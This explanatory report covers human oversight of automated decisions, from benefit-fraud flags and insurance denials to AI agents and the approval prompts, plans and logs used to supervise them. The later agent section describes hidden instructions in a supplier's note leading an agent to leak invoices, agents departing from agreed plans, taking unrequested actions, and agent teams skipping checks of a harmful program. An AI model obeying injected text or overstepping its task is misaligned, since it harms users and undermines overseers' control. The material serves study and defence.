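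The calculation changes if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose all 25 corrections reversed wrongful refusals of honest claimants, and all 35 new errors were payments of fraudulent claims. A council that considers a wrongful refusal four times as bad as a wrongful payment would give the corrections a weight of 100 and the new errors a weight of 35. It should be pleased with the officer's changes, even though they lowered accuracy.

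To override the software well, the officer needs to know roughly how often it errs on claims of this type and which mistakes the council most wants to avoid. The officer also needs evidence that the software did not have or used wrongly. An officer who doubts a claim more because the claimant recently moved house may be counting the move twice if it already contributed to the flag.

Learning all this on the job is difficult, because the officer who refuses an honest claim never hears about the mistake if the claimant gives up. Constant advice doesn't necessarily teach people when to use it, either. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people who received algorithmic advice on every case often failed to recognise when it would help them most. People who received it only at selected moments responded to it more and made more accurate predictions. The study also found signs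 that people came to imitate the algorithm, which could lead them to absorb its biases as well as its strengths.

### What operators stand to lose

Even an officer who knows a flag is probably wrong may have good personal reasons to accept it. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that research on oversight has focused on people's mental limitations and neglected the circumstances they work in. She uses the Polish case to show that policy, organisation, professional factors and technology all affect what caseworkers do.

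Caseload is the most obvious pressure. Accepting a result may take one click, while overriding it means finding evidence and writing a justification as other claimants wait. Targets can also favour particular decisions. Polish job centres with better performance figures received extra money, which they could pay to staff as bonuses. This encouraged staff to give places on employment programmes to the people most likely to find work anyway. If the council judges its officer by the amount of benefit refused, paying a flagged claim will count against the officer even when payment is the correct decision.

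The officer may also get into more trouble for ignoring a flag than for following one. If the officer pays a flagged claim that proves fraudulent, there is a record that they disregarded the computer's warning. If they refuse an honest claim, the claimant may not complain, and the officer can say that the system had flagged it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility.

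Suppose a wrongful payment would be ten times as bad for the officer personally, in reprimands and worry, as a wrongful refusal. By the same reasoning as for the flagging threshold, the officer is better off paying only if the probability that the claim is honest exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. But a council that considers a wrongful refusal four times as bad as a wrongful payment would want the officer to pay whenever that probability exceeds 20%. When the probability is between 20% and 91%, the officer is better off refusing a claim that the council would want paid. Training the officer to estimate the probability more accurately would not remove this conflict.

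Evidence from courts suggests that recommendations alter such calculations. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail in Kentucky, where judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. The state was using algorithms before it introduced the recommendations, so she could separate the effect of receiving a recommendation from the effect of seeing a prediction. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright finds this consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of the decision for the judge, who has some protection from blame if a person released on the system's recommendation is later arrested.

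The effect of making operators more accountable depends on what they expect to be criticised for. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites research in which people who felt accountable for their decisions examined them more thoroughly and showed less automation bias, and it suggests direct contact between operators and the people affected. However, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Voters are more likely to hear about a crime by someone a judge released than about a person jailed unnecessarily, so public scrutiny may have made release the riskier choice for the judge.

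Meyer describes an operator who may be faulted whether they approve or override the software's output. If the software seldom fails, the operator will approve nearly everything, and will look foolish if they override a correct output. When the software does fail, the same operator may be blamed for approving its output, which makes them what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

### When operators have different aims

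So far, a good override has meant one that serves the organisation's goals. But an operator may disagree with those goals or not know them. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the people who introduce a system for a social purpose from the people who make the final decisions about individuals. The final decision-makers can correct the system's mistakes, but they can also frustrate its purpose, even without intending to.

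A few overrides can lead to unequal treatment. Suppose the council wants to treat two districts equally, and 50 of its 100 flagged claims come from each. The officer sympathises with one district, pays ten of its flagged claims and refuses the other 90. This changes only 1% of the 1,000 decisions, but leaves 40 refusals in one district and 50 in the other.

Tschiatschek and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation using a standard dataset of 506 records on Boston housing. They trained a model to balance accuracy against two fairness goals, then looked for other weightings of those goals that would have led to nearly the same decisions. They found a wide range of such weightings, even when they allowed only 1% of decisions to differ. An operator allowed to change one decision in a hundred could therefore, in effect, replace the managers' priorities with quite different ones.

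Well-meant corrections could also widen disparities. When simulated operators changed decisions to match the outcomes recorded in the data, accuracy rose from 0.45 to 0.55, but the disparity linked to the proportion of Black residents grew from 6.65 to 7.99 on the researchers' measure. The researchers attribute this kind of worsening to bias in the recorded outcomes. The test set was small and the operators were computer programs, so the exercise shows that this can happen, but not how often.

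Managers can therefore also choose the wrong software if they ignore which mistakes the operator can catch. One model might make 90 mistakes that the officer cannot notice, while another makes 100, of which 30 are obvious from the claimant's file. The first is more accurate alone, but with an attentive officer the second could leave only 70 mistakes. Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend that managers explain their goals to operators and tell them about the overall pattern of decisions, which no operator can see from their own cases alone.

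People can disagree about whether an operator is correcting a system or undermining it. Some Polish counsellors made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile, whatever score the software would have given them. The counsellors may have thought this was realistic for people far from ready for work. But it also shut those people out of most employment programmes, under a rule that neither parliament nor the system's designers had adopted.

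## How does the user interface shape human involvement?

The user interface is everything through which an operator receives an output and responds to it, including what appears on the screen, in what order, and how much work each response takes. Designers can alter any of this without changing the algorithm, and doing so affects what the operator can add. For example, the screen Polish counsellors used was designed to require a typed justification for changing a profile but not for accepting it.

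### The evidence beside the output

If the screen shows the council's officer the two conflicting records, and not just a red mark, the officer may notice that they belong to different people. If it shows the whole file, an officer with time to read it may find a letter that explains the mismatch. The hotline workers in Allegheny County could still consult the original records, and they recognised many families whose risk scores were too low.

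An operator who reads a summary saves time but depends on whatever produced it. The UK Home Office has introduced two AI tools for asylum caseworkers, which the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group criticises in *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026). Both use OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. One summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, and the other answers questions about the government's policy documents on particular countries. The tools write new text instead of retrieving existing passages, so either can leave out a fact that matters to the asylum claim. Open Rights Group presents this as a risk of the design, which does not establish how often it happens.

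Omissions are especially hard for an operator to catch. A wrong date in a summary may look odd, but if the summary leaves out an applicant's account of being tortured, nothing on the screen looks wrong. Links from each sentence to the transcript would help a caseworker check what the summary includes, but finding omissions means reading the transcript, which uses up the time the summary saved.

### Scores, recommendations and explanations

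The same prediction can appear as a score, such as 0.83, or as a recommendation, such as "refuse". Albright's research on bail suggests that the format matters, because judges responded to the recommendation itself as well as to the prediction behind it. A score is only useful if the operator knows what it means and how the organisation weighs false positives against false negatives. A council that wants all its officers to apply the same cut-off has a reason to prefer recommendations, though a nervous officer may treat one as an order.

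Explaining an AI system's output may not help people judge it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied three sets of tasks in which people judged whether reviews were positive or negative or answered questions from a law school admission test. Help from an AI system about as accurate as they were improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between experiments that gave people explanations and those that did not.

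Later work suggests that an explanation helps when it makes the AI's answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies with a total of 731 people, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. How much people over-relied on the AI depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much they could earn by being right. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. In the council's case, the officer would know which payslip to look for if the explanation were "Claim states £900 a month; employer reported £1,400 in March" rather than "unusual income pattern", which gives them nothing to check.

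### Judging before seeing the output

Designers can try to reduce the anchoring seen among the pathologists by making people think before they accept an output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such designs cognitive forcing functions. They asked 199 people to change an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In one design, people chose before seeing the AI's advice and could then revise their choice. In another they had to wait for the advice, and in a third they saw it only if they clicked to request it.

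People relied on wrong advice less with these designs than when the advice and an explanation appeared immediately. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A manager who chooses the interface staff like best could therefore easily choose the one that makes them least careful. The designs also helped more when people generally enjoyed effortful thinking.

The council would find it difficult to copy the design in which people decide first. Its officer receives only flagged claims, so even if the red mark were hidden, the officer would know before opening a file that the software had flagged the claim. The council could mix 20 unflagged claims in with the 100 flagged ones and reveal which were which after the officer had entered a provisional decision. The officer would then have a sixth less time for each claim in the same working hours.

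### The effort of disagreeing

The Home Office also has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which searches migrants' records and recommends what immigration enforcement staff should consider doing next. Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year obtaining documents about it through freedom of information requests. *Automating the hostile environment*, its October 2024 report, says that officials must give an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that officials with targets and a backlog will be tempted to accept.

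The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) summarises the account of IPIC that the Home Office gave to the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection and freedom of information. According to the Home Office, IPIC only makes recommendations, staff are encouraged to reject any they consider inappropriate, and there are no targets for acceptances or rejections. Accepting a recommendation has no effect until staff enter the action in the main casework system. The Commissioner accepted this account but did not need to find out how carefully officials consider each recommendation, because the dispute was about which documents the Home Office could keep secret.

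The two sides also disagree about what the tool influences. Privacy International points to training materials that mention deportations and bail conditions. The Home Office replies that IPIC suggests which case to work on, never whether to grant an application or bail, and the Commissioner agreed. In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the Commissioner about IPIC and a second tool. Its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* objects to "design nudges" that encourage users to accept recommendations, among many other alleged breaches of data protection law.

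Having to use a second system weakens the campaigners' argument a little, since accepting a recommendation may take more steps overall than rejecting one. But the extra step is clerical work after the official has decided, whereas having to explain a rejection makes the official justify disagreeing with the computer. The difference in time limits is harder to defend, because an official who accepts a recommendation too hastily has less time to correct the mistake than one who rejects it too hastily.

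There are good reasons to ask for explanations of overrides. They help designers find faulty rules, and they help managers notice an official who makes exceptions only for people he likes. The difficulty is that writing them takes time, which can limit how often an operator is able to disagree. Suppose the council's officer has 400 minutes for 100 flagged claims. Refusing a claim takes three minutes, and paying it takes eight, because the officer must also collect evidence and write a justification. If the officer pays x claims, the work takes:

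3 × (100 − x) + 8 × x = 300 + 5x minutes

This fits into 400 minutes only if x is 20 or less. If 30 of the flagged claims are honest, at least ten honest claimants will be refused or left waiting, even if the officer recognises all 30 immediately. The council's records would show a 20% override rate, which a manager might take as the officer's opinion of the software.

The council could require a two-minute note for each refusal as well. That would make the two choices more equal, but the officer would need at least 500 minutes. Making it quicker to pay a claim would be better. If the officer could choose a reason from a menu and attach the relevant document, so that paying took four minutes, the officer would have time to pay every flagged claim if necessary. The menu would need a free-text option because, as the Polish counsellors found, no fixed list covers every case.

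### Defaults, time and batch approval

A default is what happens if the operator does nothing. Suppose the officer falls behind and leaves 20 flagged claims unread, of which six are honest and 14 fraudulent. If the software refuses unread claims after seven days, six honest people lose their benefit. If it pays unread claims instead, 14 fraudulent claims succeed. A council that considers a wrongful refusal four times as bad as a wrongful payment should prefer to pay, because six refusals would then be as bad as 24 wrongful payments, while a council that weighs the mistakes equally should prefer to refuse. The default matters more as the officer's workload grows.

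In March 2023, after an investigation with The Capitol Forum, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, refused some claims by default and let doctors confirm many refusals at once. Software compared claims with a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which Cigna would pay for them, and turned down those that did not match. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so the refusals went to Cigna's medical directors, who signed them in batches. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

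Internal documents showed that the doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 of them, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. At five minutes a claim, it would have taken about 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Telling that doctor to be more careful would have been pointless without a very large cut in the number of claims. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard that showed how quickly they had cleared these cases.

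Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not see patients' records in this process. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test after Cigna refused to cover it as not medically necessary. The test had confirmed that he had a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent doctor overturned the refusal seven months after the test. A slower review may therefore still fail if the reviewer applies the wrong criterion.

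Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete", and that it was incorrect to say that doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. In a public statement, Cigna (2023) described the process, known as PxDx or "procedure to diagnosis", as a way to speed up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a list of key facts, it added that the software matches codes that physicians submit.

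Cigna's point about speed is compatible with the criticism of its doctors for mass refusals, because claims that match the list can be paid at once while the others are refused. Faster payment was not the only purpose. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that the change would lead it to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million. But ProPublica could not establish what share of all the claims in the system ended in refusal.

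Few patients were likely to correct the doctors' mistakes. Cigna estimated in one document that 5% would appeal. Patients who later sued the company put the figure at roughly 0.2%, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. Cigna rejected their allegations.

Handling cases in batches can improve a review. Suppose 20 of the council's flags arose because one employer reported annual pay as monthly pay. An officer might miss the error if the claims are scattered over several days, but an officer who sees them together may spot it immediately and could then safely clear that mismatch for all 20. Refusing 20 claims together is riskier, because any one of them may have an explanation that the others lack.

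### Which options the operator can choose

An interface can also prevent an operator from making certain choices. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects people's decisions and sense of responsibility. They analysed data from 274 people who each watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone. In every video the drone got into trouble, for instance because of bad weather, and an alarm signalled that the participant had to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Some could choose any of the six, while for others an AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one available.

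In the first nine videos, the correct action was always among the remaining actions. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience one. They then rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were for the crash.

People with one available action made more correct decisions than everyone else, and made them faster. They also felt less responsible for the crash, and felt that they had done less to cause it and understood it less. People with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed or felt responsibility. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between any of the groups. The detailed results show that people with one action and people with six rated the system's responsibility differently, although the paper's abstract reports no difference.

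The improvement in accuracy came from the software. When the only available action is always correct, a participant just has to click it in time. If the software had left a wrong action, participants could only have rejected it. That would not have saved the drone, and they did it in fewer than 2% of all decisions. Going from six actions to two removed four wrong answers but did not measurably improve participants' choices. In this experiment, restricting the options helped only when a single action was left. Faas and colleagues therefore question whether organisations should have to keep a human overseer in such cases.

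They find the results for two and four actions encouraging, because designers could remove bad options without making operators feel less responsible. However, they warn that this may tempt designers to offer pseudo-choices, which appear to give the operator control but cannot prevent the harm. The council would be offering a pseudo-choice if the only buttons on its screen were "refuse" and "refuse and investigate". The officer would have to think about which to press, and the system would record a human decision, but an honest claimant would lose the benefit either way.

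Faas and colleagues conclude that participants felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. In the tenth video, however, none of the actions could have prevented the crash, yet people who had several to choose from felt more responsible than people who had one. They could not have known that their choice made no difference, and in the earlier videos it had mattered. Even so, it seems a choice only has to look meaningful for people to feel responsible. This is worrying because it means an organisation cannot rely on its operators' sense of responsibility as evidence that they have any control.

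The participants were not experts and no real drone was at risk, so professionals might react differently. The researchers also did not ask about the organisation that had deployed the drone, which many people might have blamed.

### When operators redo the machine's work

Checking every output, instead of approving them all, can also defeat the purpose of using software. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops with 12 people who had experience of marking students' work, in four groups of three. The participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's marks for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Most began by marking each answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One participant blamed the layout, which looked so much like an ordinary set of exam answers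 that they "reverted to old habits of grading exams".

The groups then looked for ways to select the answers that most needed a person to check them. They suggested answers with unusually high or low marks, those where a student had narrowly failed, and those where the AI was least confident. The selection affects which mistakes an overseer can correct. One participant concentrated on answers with full marks, so could only take marks away, and found this unpleasant. Another looked for students who might fail because of the AI's mistakes, and found the work more satisfying. Similarly, if the council's officer reads only flagged claims, they can clear honest people who were wrongly flagged but will never notice a fraud or an underpayment among the other 900.

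Each group also designed an interface on paper. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each result and included only one to finish the whole task. Faas and colleagues suggest offering a "change grading" button without an "accept" button, to discourage people from re-marking everything. This could suit a task where an overseer is supposed to check a sample. But the design also makes acceptance the default, so the records would no longer show whether someone had checked an unchanged answer or nobody had opened it. That would be a serious drawback for benefit refusals, where each claimant may want to know whether a person considered the case.

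Participants also wanted the interface to include confidence scores, highlighted passages and a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers with colleagues. Some wanted the AI to behave like a colleague, and one group designed a penguin that danced when a student gave a good answer. The workshops are useful evidence of what overseers find missing, but nobody tested whether these features would help them catch more mistakes. The experiments on explanations and forced reflection are a reason for caution, because the features people like may not be the ones that make them careful.

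### What a better interface cannot repair

A longer study tried some of these ideas in a real job. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors supervised an AI learning assistant that 159 statistics students used for exercises. Each week, every tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. They had considerable freedom in how they did this and could manage the workload, but they found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments had any effect.

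In the ninth week the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors could now:

- filter conversations, for example by length;
- save a conversation for later;
- share one with other tutors;
- receive feedback on their own comments;
- send a message to a student;
- see the assistant behave differently, after the researchers had revised its instructions to reflect the tutors' earlier comments.

The filter and the sharing page were the most popular features. The filter let tutors choose more interesting conversations, and sharing gave them what one called "a sense of community". In questionnaires, all but one of the tutors reported a greater sense of mastering the task. However, all but one rated the task as no more sociable than before, or less so, even though they had praised the sharing page. The researchers think the page may have made tutors notice how little contact they had with students.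 The study covered eight people and about three weeks of use, and it introduced all the changes together, so it cannot establish how much any single feature helped. It also measured how tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they found.

Some complaints persisted whatever the screen showed. The tutors still doubted that their comments mattered, and they had reason to, because the researchers had used those comments to change the assistant only once. A counter showing "12 comments sent" would not have helped. Faas and colleagues conclude that when overseers' interventions do not reach the system or the people it affects, the oversight arrangement is at fault, not the interface. The council would have the same problem if its officer reported a faulty rule and nobody had the job of correcting it. An interface also cannot supply staff or authority that the organisation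 has not provided.

Making the task more rewarding can also weaken oversight. Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, but Faas and colleagues point out that people who learn from a system may adopt its framing of cases and so lose some of the independence they need to judge it. They draw on a distinction by Baum and Laux between overseers who form their own judgement and those whose judgement rests partly on the system's account of the case. An asylum caseworker who reads only an AI summary is in the second group, however carefully they read it.

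The tutors also disagreed about what a good answer was. One noticed that he had criticised something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. The tutors asked for a common standard so that their comments would be fair. An interface could have displayed one, or shown tutors where they disagreed, but someone responsible for the course had to decide how much help the assistant should give. The council may face the same problem if one officer refuses claims with unexplained cash deposits and another pays them. Software can show the two officers' decisions side by side, but the outcome will depend on which officer opens the claim unless the council decides what counts as sufficient proof of income.

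## What changes when the software acts as well as advises?

The council's fraud software only flags a name, while an AI agent goes on to take further steps. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a language model with instructions and with tools for looking things up and taking actions, such as sending an email or changing a record. The model chooses a step, uses a tool, reads the result and chooses again, until it finishes the task, reaches a limit or hands over to a person. Its output is therefore a series of actions, each of which depends on the ones before.

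### One refund claim, step by step

Suppose the council's finance office uses an agent to handle refund claims from suppliers. A caterer writes that the council deducted £900 from an invoice for late delivery, but that the delivery was on time. An officer asks the agent to deal with the claim.

| Point in the task | What happens | What a person could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the claim arrives | The council sets the agent's instructions and permissions | Cap payments, or forbid changes to bank details |
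| Planning | The agent lists the steps it intends to take | Correct or reject the plan |
| Gathering evidence | It opens the contract and the delivery log | Deny access to a file, or supply a missing one |
| Judging the claim | It concludes that the delivery was on time | Correct the conclusion, if the agent pauses or someone is watching |
| Paying | It submits a payment of £900 | Refuse the payment |
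| Replying | It emails the caterer and closes the case | Stop the email, though the money has gone |
| Afterwards | The log shows each action | Recover the money and change the instructions |

The officer takes part in the decision only where the agent has to wait for approval. If the council requires approval only for payments, the agent will have selected and interpreted all the evidence by the time it asks. If it opened the delivery log for the wrong depot, the payment request would still show a genuine supplier and the right amount, so the officer would see nothing odd on the screen.

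An agent with permission to act will do so unless somebody stops it, whereas a flag changes nothing until the officer acts on it. Some of the agent's effects are permanent. The council might recover £900 from the next invoice, but it cannot unsend an email that contained another supplier's prices.

### Operators as part-designers

The designers of the fraud software had finished most of their work before the officer opened a claim, but an agent's operator adds to the design with every request. For example, the same system behaves differently when told "settle this claim" than when told "settle this claim, but check with the depot first".

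The model's developer has already fixed part of that behaviour through training, including how readily the agent stops to ask a question. The deploying organisation fixes more when it chooses the agent's tools, permissions and standing instructions. OpenAI suggests using a language model to turn existing policy documents into instructions. This could change a rule by accident, as coding did in Colorado. An officer can at least read instructions in plain English, but the agent may not follow them.

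For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in the summer of 2025 about the agents that write code for them. One developer constantly revised a file of standing instructions and called it "the most important asset". Others kept the default settings. Some choices belonged to colleagues. One developer had to ask another team to install the agent and did not choose the model behind it. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same large technology company, so other workplaces may divide these choices differently.

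How much freedom people give an agent depends a good deal on individual habit. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how much freedom they gave agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, compared with 2.1% for differences between kinds of work. If council officers are similar, two of them could supervise the same agent very differently on the same sort of claim.

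When design is shared, the system can also end up following a rule that nobody chose. Suppose the officer writes "pay routine claims", the finance manager sets no cap, and the model treats anything below £5,000 as routine. Nobody chose that limit, just as nobody may have chosen a fraud threshold of 0.5 that came with the software.

### Prompts, plans, logs and summaries

An agent's operator works mainly with prompts to allow or refuse a particular action, a plan of the steps the agent intends to take, a log of the steps it took, and the agent's own summary of the work.

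*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that problems with how users reviewed the agent's actions had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not tell users enough about the action. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

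Even a clear approval prompt shows only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a report. The agent then requests approval to send the report to the auditor. It has permission to send files, and the auditor is an approved recipient, but sending this file would break the user's rule.

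Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Volunteers approved 55% of the requests that broke the user's rules when they saw a plain prompt, 32.5% when they saw the original rule and a full log in time order, and 24.2% when the same facts were arranged to connect the earlier steps to the pending action. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but people clearly did better with the history than without it. With the history, they also took about twice as long over each decision and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

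Plans let an operator correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. However, in *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who work with coding agents, and six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or passed straight through them. One had become used to pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Interviewees also warned that agents may depart from an accepted plan, and one had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then omit them. Felder and colleagues built an interface that marks a plan's assumptions and lets people comment on individual parts. In a trial, 16 developers reported more control with it than with the ordinary planning screens, but took longer to review their plans.

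### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of its plans. The approval rate may be high simply because most of the actions were safe.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is stronger evidence. In it, 1,053 paid testers used the agent, and one prompt in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone.

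The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but they had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. People may take more care with files that matter to them. Anthropic also sells the product and was explaining why it had made automated checking the default. Even so, these commands were obviously dangerous, and a council officer would probably not do much better at spotting subtler errors after 50 prompts.

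Experienced users are less likely to manually approve an agent's actions, but they have not necessarily stopped supervising it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. More experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction.

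Reviews of finished code are less reassuring. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, and wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Their approval of changes written by people fell over the same period, so they had not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues suspect habituation, in which repeated exposure makes people less attentive. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the year. If the agents were improving, it would be reasonable for reviewers to comment less and approve more.

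People who check an agent's results carefully do not always check its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not, possibly because heavy users encounter more of both.

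### How developers supervise agents

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed supervised the agent mainly before and after it worked, and rarely watched it live. They set permissions, wrote instructions, agreed a plan and broke large tasks into small ones, then reviewed the code. To save time in review, some assumed the agent had followed the plan, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

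In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. Permission prompts concern single actions, so they may miss much of what operators want to correct. In *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users wanted an agent to check in at key milestones.

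Developers also pass supervision to other agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that they delegated review most extensively, often so that agents could make routine checks before a person reviewed the rest. Code suits this arrangement because a program can test it, whereas the council's officer has no comparable test for whether a caterer deserves a refund.

### When several agents share the work

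A team of agents may check its work less than one agent would. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine using the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The researchers set goals of catching at least 95% of cases and spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

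On average, the single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the teams' programs did. The gap ranged from about one point to 59 across the five Claude models tested. Agents in teams were less likely to test the assembled program, to discover that it was harming patients, or to try to fix the problem once they had. Statistically, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap.

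Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised detection by 26 points over the ordinary team. The gain was 32 points when the manager also wrote a safety document for everyone. Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that it was responsible for safety.

The evidence was weaker on a second task, building a news recommender that limited misinformation. Teams again did worse, but a safety lead alone helped inconsistently. The failure to check and fix explained part of the gap consistently for only one model. All the models came from Anthropic, and another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour from their transcripts.

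Srinivasan and colleagues call the pattern diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on people. In experiments that Darley and Latané published in 1968, people were less likely to help in an emergency when they believed that others had also heard it. The agents behave similarly, but this does not make them morally responsible for anything. A bystander may expect someone else to act, whereas an agent's training to follow instructions can keep it within the subtask assigned by the people who set up the team. If the council gives one agent the contract, another the delivery log and a third the payment, somebody at the council has to make sure the arrangement includes a check of the whole claim. For people, dividing work this way also makes blame harder to assign, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

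### Reviewing every step or setting limits

The best argument for reviewing every step is that a person can stop a harmful action before it happens, including one that nobody thought to prohibit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides some support. In its experiment, 113 non-programmers supervised 18 actions by a simulated agent, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants reviewed each action themselves, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The group that set rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that reviewed each action, and 14.5 points less than the group that relied on the automated reviewer.

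The rules did badly largely because people avoided committing themselves. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well firm limits work. The study also used 18 actions with plain descriptions, which are far less tiring to review than a day of technical prompts.

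The main drawback of reviewing every step is the attention it takes. Suppose the council's agent handles 100 refund claims a week and takes 12 actions on each, so the officer receives 1,200 prompts. At 16 seconds each, roughly the median for a plain prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the officer would spend nearly five and a half hours approving them. If the officer reviewed only the 100 decisions to pay or refuse, the same time would allow more than three minutes for each, enough to open the delivery log. Faas and colleagues argue that an approval people give as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all".

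Firm limits do not depend on anyone's attention. An agent without access to bank details cannot change them, even if the officer is too tired to notice an attempt. But someone has to foresee the danger, and a series of permitted actions can get around a simple limit. A cap of £500 per payment would not stop two payments of £450 for the same claim, so the council would also need a cap on the total. Limits can also take account of earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where a file's contents came from and blocks forbidden transfers. In tests with one agent, it cut the share of cases in which a harmful action took effect from 43.3% to 5%.

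Auditing finished cases catches some of the errors that the limits miss, but only after they have happened. If the agent decides 2% of claims wrongly, a random sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one error, and raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of 149. Audits are therefore better at revealing a recurring fault than at protecting a particular supplier. They also need records, and only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited agents' actions. An organisation that drops step-by-step approval without keeping a usable log removes a check without replacing it.

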